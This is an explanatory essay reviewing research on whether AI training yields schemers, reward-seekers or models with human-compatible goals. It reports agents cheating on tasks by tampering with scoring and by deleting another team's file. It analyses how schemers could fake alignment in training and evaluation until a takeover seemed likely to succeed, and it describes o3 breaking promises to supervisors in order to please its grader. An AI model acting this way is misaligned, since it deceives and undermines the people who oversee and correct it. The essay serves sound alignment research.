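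Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added good examples. The effect of early training had persisted, as it did in the maze agents. But the model with added bad examples ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made that behaviour easier for later training to suppress. The effects of a prior can therefore persist without simply adding to those of later training.

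The scenarios tested which of two written options a model selected, not whether it would act that way. The models were also far smaller than leading models and had much less training after pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can change the prior, but it doesn't show how much of that change would remain after the long reinforcement learning that leading models now undergo.

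*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested on a smaller scale how pretraining affects the spread of bad behaviour, using artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version. The researchers pretrained models on different mixtures, trained them on the normal versions, and then taught them the misaligned version of a single task. For a hard task, the ratio of misalignment on other tasks to misalignment on that task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the pretraining data contained more of the misaligned versions. How broadly misalignment generalises seems to depend partly on whether pretraining has already connected the behaviours.

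### Whether preferences converge

Companies train their models separately, but on overlapping text. If this text largely determines the prior, different models should have similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, swapping the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

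They summarised the answers by giving each event *x* an average value μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the average values differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

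More capable models fitted this formula better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. As capability increased, different models also gave events more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data cause this convergence, but did not test this explanation.

Other explanations are possible. Companies fine-tune their models to be similar kinds of assistant. Better models may also answer more consistently, which would make them look more alike even if their preferences had not changed. For example, if half the variation in each model's scores is random noise, the scores of two models with identical preferences will have a correlation of only 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be 0.9.

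A forced choice between two sentences is also a limited measure of what a model pursues, because it has no option for indifference and its results can conflict with the same model's answers in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many such choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but note that it may deny this when asked directly. When questions allowed free-form answers, the largest models picked the outcome they had rated highest only a little over 60% of the time. The convergence is therefore better evidence about how models answer similar questions than about the goals they would pursue as agents.

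### Differences between deployed models

Tests of AI agents at work show much less agreement. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

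The rates for twenty models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Faisal reports the two extremes, Gray Swan's page gives the figure for Gemini 4 Neon, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the others in this table.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
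| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Developers trained all these models by gradient descent, but the highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Gradient descent alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats, and at least some of the developers' other choices have large effects.

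Gradient descent could still contribute to a tendency the models share. Even the best model cheated occasionally, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its tests of capability (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). But shared incentives could explain the tendency equally well. If reinforcement learning sometimes rewards cheating, many training methods would produce models that cheat.

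The comparison also can't show which choices account for the differences in cheating rates. The models differ in their pretraining text, size, architecture, reinforcement-learning tasks and safeguards against undeserved reward, and possibly in their optimisers. Comparing models from one developer removes only some of these differences. Google DeepMind's two models, for example, are from different generations, and their rates are 8.0% and 62.8%. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques explain the differences. That is plausible, but testing it would require controlled training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained network with the same tasks and rewards, changing only the optimiser. They could then keep the optimiser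 fixed and change the rewards, to compare how much each affects the rate of cheating.

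## Whether counting possible goals predicts what training finds

Nobody knows how to measure directly which goals a large model's training favours. Some researchers have instead tried to predict the outcome from the number of goals that would fit. The counting argument runs as follows:

1. Many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training.
2. Very few of them are the goal that the developer intended.
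3. Training will therefore probably produce a model with some other goal.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a version of the counting argument about schemers, models that behave well in training only to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A non-schemer has to value the coins (the intended goal), something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. But a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins now and protect its chance of power later. So among the possible models that earn high reward, there seem to be more schemers than non-schemers.

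Carlsmith counts only models that earn high reward. This restriction matters because training selects for such models. Similarly, factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car, because they do not arrange the parts at random.

### The strict and hazy versions

In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, SGD is about equally likely to select each model, so it will probably select a schemer if schemers outnumber other models. He is not convinced, because SGD might prefer one class of models to another. He gives more weight to a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this version is unprincipled and informal.

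In his analogy, a man called Bob eats out in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, the probability that he eats Chinese food is about 91%. If he picks a cuisine first and we know nothing about his tastes, the probability is 50%. The number of restaurants seems relevant, but it is hard to say how much.

Training might easily overcome even an enormous difference in the counts. Carlsmith illustrates this with a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, a hundred extra steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if something in training favours the non-schemer.

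*Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

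### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything on that data. So there are more ways to overfit, and by this reasoning SGD should select a network that does.

They apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who trained transformers to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is

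$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

Belrose and Pope give the size of the training set as 992 addition problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit all of them. A function chosen at random from these would get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right, or 0.005%. Yet trained networks learn to solve addition problems they have not seen. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

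Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them can't explain why ordinary training generalizes well. Huang, Goldstein and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) by deliberately training "poisoned" networks, using an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. In a task with two classes, the poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Some of the poisoned networks were close to the path that SGD took through parameter space.

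The researchers attribute SGD's success to volume. They estimated that the region of low loss around a good solution had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the region around a bad one. The regions' widths did not look dramatically different, but small differences compound over many parameters. With a million parameters, a region that is 2.3% narrower in every direction has 10,000 orders of magnitude less volume.

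Later measurements found an effect in the same direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that poisoned solutions had less volume on handwritten digits and small photographs, even when the mislabelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports the same pattern using a faster method, though without exact volumes to check it against. Volume doesn't fully explain generalisation, because gradient descent often generalises better than random sampling. But the functions that fit the training data are clearly far from equally probable.

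### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make dice fair. In other cases the answer can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than half a metre. If all volumes are equally likely, only one in eight does.

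Counting goals has the same problem. If we list only "sink" and "window", each gets a probability of one half. But we could split the window goal into thousands of goals by specifying what the robot will do with the cups after some future date, and we could do the same with the sink goal. The training data would not determine which list to use.

In a reply beneath *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith argues that people need some way to reason when they know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to give each resident about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to be fair. He also doubts that the parody tells us much about schemers. Suppose Bob went golfing last week in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to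 the cinema. Bob evidently likes golf, but that doesn't help much in guessing where he had dinner.

We can learn about scheming from the fact that networks generalise only if we know which property SGD favours and whether schemers lack it. If it favours simplicity, schemers might be simple too. So the parody defeats the strict argument when that argument is about functions, but not the hazy one, which starts from not knowing what SGD favours. Carlsmith accepts, though, that good evidence about what SGD favours could quickly outweigh the hazy argument.

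### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who had argued from double descent that inductive biases matter in large models, replied differently in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agrees that counting functions is worthless, but he would count algorithms instead. If a computer runs an endless string of random bits as a program, as in the typing monkey example, a program of *n* bits has probability 2^−*n*, because the bits after the first *n* can be anything.

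This kind of count correctly predicts that a learner will generalise. Each sum in the addition task takes about 14.3 bits to record, so a program that memorises 992 of them needs at least 14,000 bits. If a program that adds needs 500 bits, it is more than 2^13,000 times as probable as all the memorising programs combined, whatever they do on other problems.

Hubinger then applies the method to goals. He assumes that an aligned model and a deceptive one need the same knowledge and the same planning ability, so that they differ only in their objectives. Specifying the aligned objective takes *a* bits. For a deceptive model, *l* bits specify that the objective is long-term, and another *b* bits specify which long-term objective it is. Since any setting of those *b* bits will do, the deceptive objectives have a total probability of 2^−*l*, and

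$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})}=\frac{2^{-l}}{2^{-a}}=2^{a-l}$$

For example, if *a* = 50, *l* = 30 and *b* = 40, each deceptive objective takes 70 bits, which makes it about a million times less probable than the aligned one. But there are about a trillion deceptive objectives, so together they are about a million times more probable than the aligned one. If *l* were 60 instead, the aligned objective would be 1,024 times as probable as all the deceptive ones combined.

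The result therefore depends on *l* being smaller than *a*, which Hubinger assumes for the sake of argument and thinks likely. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, pointed out that the calculation allows only one non-deceptive objective, although many other non-deceptive objectives might track reward almost perfectly. In the example, about a million of them at 50 bits each would cancel the deceptive objectives' advantage. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions would complicate the model.

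Belrose replied that a measure that favours short programs is not indifferent, and that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow it. Belrose thinks a better measure would be the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters. Hubinger is also willing to count over parameters, but he thinks researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to connect it with deception. His calculation therefore proves that counting can be consistent with generalisation, but it does not estimate how often real training produces schemers.

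Once each goal has a weight, counting and simplicity become two ways of describing the same measure. In a later exchange beneath the same essay, Steven Byrnes compared "the goal is" with "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter phrase is simpler and, for the same reason, can be completed in more ways, including with "aardvark" or "abacus". Another participant wondered what counting still contributed. Most guesses about a coin's bias are wrong, but someone who has seen 600 heads in 1,000 tosses can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The reply was that we can still count possibilities if we weight each one by its probability.

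### Why good performance may not rule out a schemer

A difference between overfitting and scheming weakens the parody. A test on new examples exposes a network that has only memorised its training data, but a capable schemer would pass because passing serves its goal. Byrnes argues that practically any goal is therefore compatible with all the problems a model solves in training.

In the kitchen example, moving the sink away from the window exposes a robot that simply heads for the window. But a scheming robot that wanted cups under the window could put them in the sink until nobody could retrain it, so varying the kitchens would not change the odds. Byrnes similarly argues that the CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme, so their improvement when the coin moved in a few training levels is weak evidence about models that could.

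This reply applies only to a model that already knows it is in training and can plan a long deception. Byrnes concedes that counting arguments would be negligible evidence of danger if scheming were ruled out for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes more computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Training might favour models that avoid this extra computation, though he suspects the effect could be tiny.

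Counting arguments also leave out the path that SGD takes, as Carlsmith notes. A model might acquire lasting preferences before it can scheme, much as the maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training. Which goals were easy to learn early would then matter more than how many goals a capable schemer could have.

### Whether a goal is a part of the network

What we can count also depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope describe two views. According to goal realism, a goal is a real component that explains the system's behaviour. On this view, the network has something like a slot for the goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. According to goal reductionism, a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour, and the network contains a collection of habits that different situations trigger.

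The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that the principle of indifference applies only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If a model has a separate slot that holds its goal, and that goal explains its behaviour, we could give all goals equal probability without doing the same for all behaviours. The counting argument about goals would then still work, and the parody about functions would fail. If behaviour is more fundamental than goals, either both arguments work or both fail. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's proposal, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it.

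Belrose and Pope give two main reasons to doubt that training would produce a goal slot. First, it would be wasteful, because the engine that pursues the goal would have to retain information useful only for goals the network doesn't have. Second, even an explicit inner objective can be a poor guide to what a system does. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to generate many surgical plans, then pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They expect such a system to exploit the classifier's mistakes, not to plot against anyone who might sue.

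John Wentworth objected that evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, yet they turned out very modular. Carlsmith added that someone who books a flight to New York has a representation of going there, which helps explain the booking. There is also some evidence from networks. The number that researchers could change to redirect the cheese-seeking maze agent worked roughly like a slot, but only partially, because changing it did not always redirect the agent.

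The dispute matters less than it seems to. A goal slot might make it easier to estimate the total probability of the functions that pursue a given goal, but it would not make all possible goals equally likely, because training would still have to fill the slot. Reductionism about goals doesn't rule out schemers, since a network with no slot could still behave well until it had the chance to take power.

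Belrose and Pope also use reductionism to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They reply that the frog only has to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. This is a good answer for a frog in a pond where the dots are flies, but it is less reassuring about an AI system because developers worry most about situations that training didn't include.

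### Which space to count in

In May 2026, users of the forum LessWrong debated which space a count of goals should use. The opening post described Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. No answer is correct until we know how the line is drawn, and the same may be true of a "random" goal.

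One participant answered that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space unless somebody built in a preference for them. The person who started the discussion called this a counting argument about counting arguments. By comparison, they said, perhaps only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily.

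The two disagreed less than this suggests, since both thought that a count provides some evidence. The defender of counting gave invented figures as an illustration: a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, about 20% for one built from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. On these figures, the estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training rather than on the original count.

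Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counts of possible minds with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Maynard Smith pointed out that evolution can move from one working protein to another. The proteins that detect red and green light, for example, are about 96% similar. Developers also start from existing models and human data, so Gyges would ask which minds they can reach, not how many could exist. This is a strong objection to counting all possible minds, but the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that some of the minds within reach may be bad.

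Suppose two groups of goals fit the training data equally well, one unintended (*U*) and the other intended (*I*). If *N* is the number of goals in a group and *p̄* is their average prior, the odds are

$$\frac{P(U)}{P(I)}=\frac{N_U}{N_I}\times\frac{\bar p_U}{\bar p_I}$$

A counting argument gives only the ratio of unintended to intended goals. The odds also depend on how likely training is to find each goal. If unintended goals are a million times as numerous but on average ten million times less likely to be found, the odds are ten to one in favour of an intended goal. If they are only a thousand times less likely, the odds are a thousand to one against. Measuring the bias could therefore support either side. The closest thing to such a measurement so far is Brown and Young's model of the maze agents, whose goals were all coloured shapes.

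## Whether the biases favour human-compatible values

Human-compatible values are goals that people would endorse an AI pursuing competently, such as being honest and helpful under human oversight. Nobody has measured how strongly the training of a large language model favours or disfavours such goals. People argue from general properties of neural networks, including their bias towards simple solutions and slowly varying functions, and reach different conclusions.

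### The simplicity case for schemers

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger made a detailed case for pessimism. He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then get perfect scores, and he compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, has other interests but wants to stay out of hell.

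As in his count of programs, Hubinger assumes that only the models' goals differ in complexity. A Jesus has to contain the developers' whole goal. A Luther needs only a way to pick out what the developers want, but this can be hard to get right. Similarly, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but will follow a person if it sees one first. A Pascal can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. Making the developers' goal more complicated therefore adds complexity to a Jesus and a Luther but not to a Pascal. If human values are very complicated, the bias towards simplicity should eventually favour schemers.

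Hubinger reaches the same conclusion for the case where the course of training matters. Early in training, a model might acquire a rough proxy, such as a liking for things that look like gold coins. Its understanding of the world then improves faster than the proxy does. Gradient descent could correct the proxy bit by bit, or it could make one small change so that the model wants gold coins for all time. A model with that goal has a reason to score well now, using everything it knows about what its developers want. Its scores then no longer depend on its ultimate goal, so training does little to change that goal.

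A model's goal might also be reward itself. This goal could be easy to encode, since every training task involves reward, but Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to acquire it. "Reward" could mean the result of a formula or the state of some transistors, and neither is easy to specify in terms of the things a model usually deals with.

He does not know how strong the bias towards schemers is. A bias of 10 bits would favour schemers by a factor of about a thousand, and he thinks modest changes to training might be enough to reverse it. Reversing a bias of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

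### Two measures of simplicity

Carlsmith says that "simple" can mean at least two things. Rewriting simplicity is measured by the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it has the problem that the result depends on the language. Parameter simplicity is measured by the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses this measure because parameters are a resource that SGD has to allocate. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other uses, which could raise the model's reward.

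Some people use "simple" in a third sense, to mean "probable before we look at the evidence". In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Training then tends to find simple goals by definition, but we can't infer from this which goals those are. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

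They also offer a parody of this reasoning, in which SGD should prefer networks that overfit. Such a network can give the same answer to every new question, which seems simpler than answering each one correctly. The parody works against arguments that rely on a loose, intuitive idea of simplicity, but not against those that measure simplicity by program length. A program that gives the same answer to every new question still has to store the answers to the training questions, which is what made the memorising programs so long in the addition example.

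A preference for simple patterns may help networks learn about the world because many real patterns are simple. Carlsmith notes that this explanation doesn't carry over to goals. Unless some strong form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal that a preference for simplicity could help a network find.

### What a concept costs

Carlsmith estimates how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He imagines a model with a trillion parameters that devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The cost per concept is then at most

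$$\frac{0.01\times 10^{12}}{10^{4}}=10^{6}$$

If the simplest schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. This calculation limits only the average number of parameters per concept, so a particular concept could take more. Networks may also use the same parameters for several concepts, which makes it hard to define how many any one concept takes.

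A schemer needs the concept of honesty as much as an honest model does, because it has to know what honesty is in order to fake it. The only remaining difference is how hard it is to turn that concept into a goal. Hubinger describes this step as adding a pointer to something the model already understands. Carlsmith doubts that pointing to a complicated concept is much harder than pointing to a simple one. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi takes longer to explain, but someone who understands both might find them equally easy to aim for.

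The pointers could still differ in length. If a model kept its concepts in a numbered list, it could write the number 15 in 4 bits but would need 17 for the number 125,355. Carlsmith puts a limit on this difference too. Even a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, could give each one its own 50-bit label, so an efficient system needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, then pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the concept with the shortest pointer, which is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

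This estimate assumes that the model has something like a separate slot for its goal, that its labels are reasonably efficient, and that the intended goal is about as easy to point to as an average concept. Honest helpfulness may not be a single concept. If it combined twenty concepts, the labels alone would take up to 1,000 bits, and the model would also have to encode how to weigh the concepts against each other. However, a schemer may need extra parameters to work out when to cooperate and when to stop. Hubinger's comparison leaves these out because it treats all the planning machinery as shared.

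### Whether 50 parameters is a small difference

If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible. But under Hubinger's way of counting programs, each extra bit halves a goal's probability, so a 50-bit advantage makes a goal 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times more probable. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD chooses models in proportion to their simplicity. The experiments on random networks did find that a function's probability can fall very steeply as its complexity rises, but those functions were tiny and none was a goal.

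A competent schemer gives the same answers as an honest model, so ordinary training data would not offset an advantage of 50 bits. That advantage could still have a significant effect on the outcome, even though Carlsmith's arithmetic shows that it is a tiny share of the network.

Carlsmith also considers a very strong simplicity bias, under which SGD always finds the simplest goal that earns full reward, whatever happened earlier in training. If the simplest long-term goal were "maximise hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and most stories about schemers involve goals closer to the training tasks, such as getting gold for all time. The maze agents also acquired preferences for the colours and shapes of the objects they had trained on, although they were far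 too limited to scheme.

Concepts that are prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals, which would avoid the hydrogen prediction. But reward and the goal the developers specified are also prominent in training, so this assumption supports the alternatives to scheming as well.

A strong bias towards simpler goals would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates in training partly to keep its goal intact, but cooperation won't protect that goal if SGD will replace it with a simpler one anyway. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

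### Human text as a source of goals

The optimistic case starts with pretraining. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about people helping, advising and keeping promises, so it doesn't have to learn these ideas from reward. Developers then describe the behaviour they want in the same terms. Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI systems made models choose better actions, which suggests that this kind of material can shift the prior a good deal.

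Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, is optimistic, assuming developers keep using pretraining and keep training models to follow directions within ethical limits. Hubinger also guesses that pretraining alone won't produce schemers, since predicting text is a simple goal. He worries more about later training stages, because by then the model knows a great deal about the world and may understand what its developers want long before it shares their goals.

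Human text also describes fraud, revenge and people who behave well only while someone is watching. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a general tendency to do harm was apparently easier to learn than a narrow habit of giving bad medical advice. Pretraining therefore makes a model's goals more likely to be recognisably human, though many such goals are bad.

### Smooth functions and sudden betrayal

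Belrose and Pope argue that spectral bias counts against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could now escape.

A small change in the input can produce a large change in a plan even when everything the network calculates varies smoothly. For example, a schemer might value continued cooperation at 8, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at 0. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, an attempt is worth 10*p*, which changes smoothly with *p*. But the schemer cooperates when *p* is 0.79 and attempts a takeover when *p* is 0.81, because it picks whichever option has the higher value. A bias towards smooth functions could make these values easier to learn without making the choice any less abrupt.

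Good behaviour also requires a model to change what it is doing abruptly. An assistant under human oversight should stop a long task as soon as someone tells it to, even if the instruction is one word in a very long conversation. A bias strong enough to rule out sudden betrayal might also make a model slow to obey that instruction.

Current models can change their behaviour in response to one sentence. In November 2026, peralice tested two of Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on one task, and taking a shortcut is very different from planning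 a takeover. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that smoothness in the input keeps behaviour stable.

The smoothness argument is more convincing for a model without a long-term plan. Training contains no examples of successful betrayal, so there is no particular reason to expect betrayal from a network that mostly extends its old habits to new situations. The argument is weakest for competent planners, which are the models people worry about.

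### The cost of extra thinking

Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument is somewhat persuasive for models that have to answer at once. But many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and each written step can build on the last, so a network limited to a little reasoning per word can still do a lot over thousands of words.

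Hubinger concedes that schemers are slower than honest models, because a schemer first has to work out that doing the task serves its own ends, while an honest model can go straight to the task. He doubts that developers can exploit this, because strong pressure towards fast computation would make models perform worse. As evidence, he cites a double descent curve for translation in which the smallest network that fitted the training data did worst on new sentences. But a network's size limits how much it can store as well as how much it can compute, so the same curve would count equally against a preference for using few parameters.

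For a model that reasons in writing, the penalty for scheming may also be very small. Adding 50 words of strategy to a 10,000-word solution makes it only 0.5% longer. Hubinger suggests that rewarding short reasoning might discourage scheming more on easy problems, where it would be a large share of the work, than on hard ones.

### Fit to reward and the prior together

Claims about simplicity, speed and smoothness all concern the prior. Alex Mallen's 2025 behavioral selection model adds the effect of reward. In it, a motive gains influence over an AI system when the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen that motive. A coding agent, for example, might earn reward for passing tests and for getting a high score from another AI model that grades its work. The agent's actions affect the reward, the reward affects which motives remain in the released system, and those motives affect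 what happens in the world afterwards.

Reward-seekers aim at the reward itself, while schemers aim at a later outcome, such as long-term power, and need to survive training to get it. A third possibility is a mixture of drives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the grader, which together earn as much as reward-seeking would. All three can behave identically in training. A model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave the same way only if the reward always agrees with that intention.

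| Motive | Fit when the reward is flawed | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Highest, if reward alone decides what survives | One motive covers every task and needs less reasoning than scheming | "Reward" may be hard to specify |
| Scheming | Highest, if the model judges its situation well | Many goals would do, including very simple ones | Extra reasoning, and mistakes about when it is safe to act |
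| Mixture of drives | Highest, if the drives cover all the training tasks | Quick to act on | Many separate parts, and little guidance on new tasks |
| Doing what developers intend | Lower | Human text and developers' instructions make it prominent | May be complicated to specify |

Mallen expects varied training to favour general motives over mixtures of drives. If an agent meets a new kind of task and none of its specialised drives apply, a general motive such as reward-seeking can still guide its behaviour, and training will strengthen that motive. If there are only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each might be enough. A schemer could also turn into a reward-seeker, because a plan it never acts on in training might gradually decay.

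### How a flawed reward can outweigh a good prior

Suppose that the prior favours the intended motive over reward-seeking by a thousand to one, but 1% of the tests are faulty and pass only programs that cheat. The honest motive then earns 0.99 on average, while reward-seeking earns 1. If each round of training multiplies the weight of each motive by what it earns, the odds in favour of reward-seeking after *t* rounds are

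$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{t}$$

The two motives are even after about 690 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds reward-seeking is ahead by 23 to one. If only one test in 10,000 is faulty, reward-seeking takes about 69,000 rounds to catch up. If no tests are faulty, both motives earn the same reward, so the outcome depends only on the prior.

Real training is more complicated than this because gradient descent doesn't start with a set of complete motives and reweight them. A few early penalties for a cheat may stop a model from discovering a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Training can also leave a motive in place when it loses only a little reward. Some maze agents kept a bad proxy this way, and a good motive could likewise survive when only 1% of tests reward cheating.

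Developers can improve the tests or change the instructions. If the instructions say that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable during training, a model no longer loses reward by following them. This technique, called inoculation prompting, helps somewhat, but Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code that misbehaviour can still appear in contexts that resemble the training.

Developers also examine a model before releasing it, and might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, which would reveal its motive. A schemer that wants to be released should decline, so such checks could remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers.

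### Measuring reward-seeking

Hubinger thought that models were unlikely to care about reward itself, but there is now some evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The study, by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

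A model that aims to please its grader acts the same as one that aims to please its developers when the grader and developers favour the same behaviour. To tell these goals apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They did not put these claims in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. The researchers then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool.

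| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar pattern in neutral matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents instead set the user against the leadership, or either of them against an invented European regulation, the average difference changed little. The models were therefore not just becoming more willing to obey anyone the documents mentioned.

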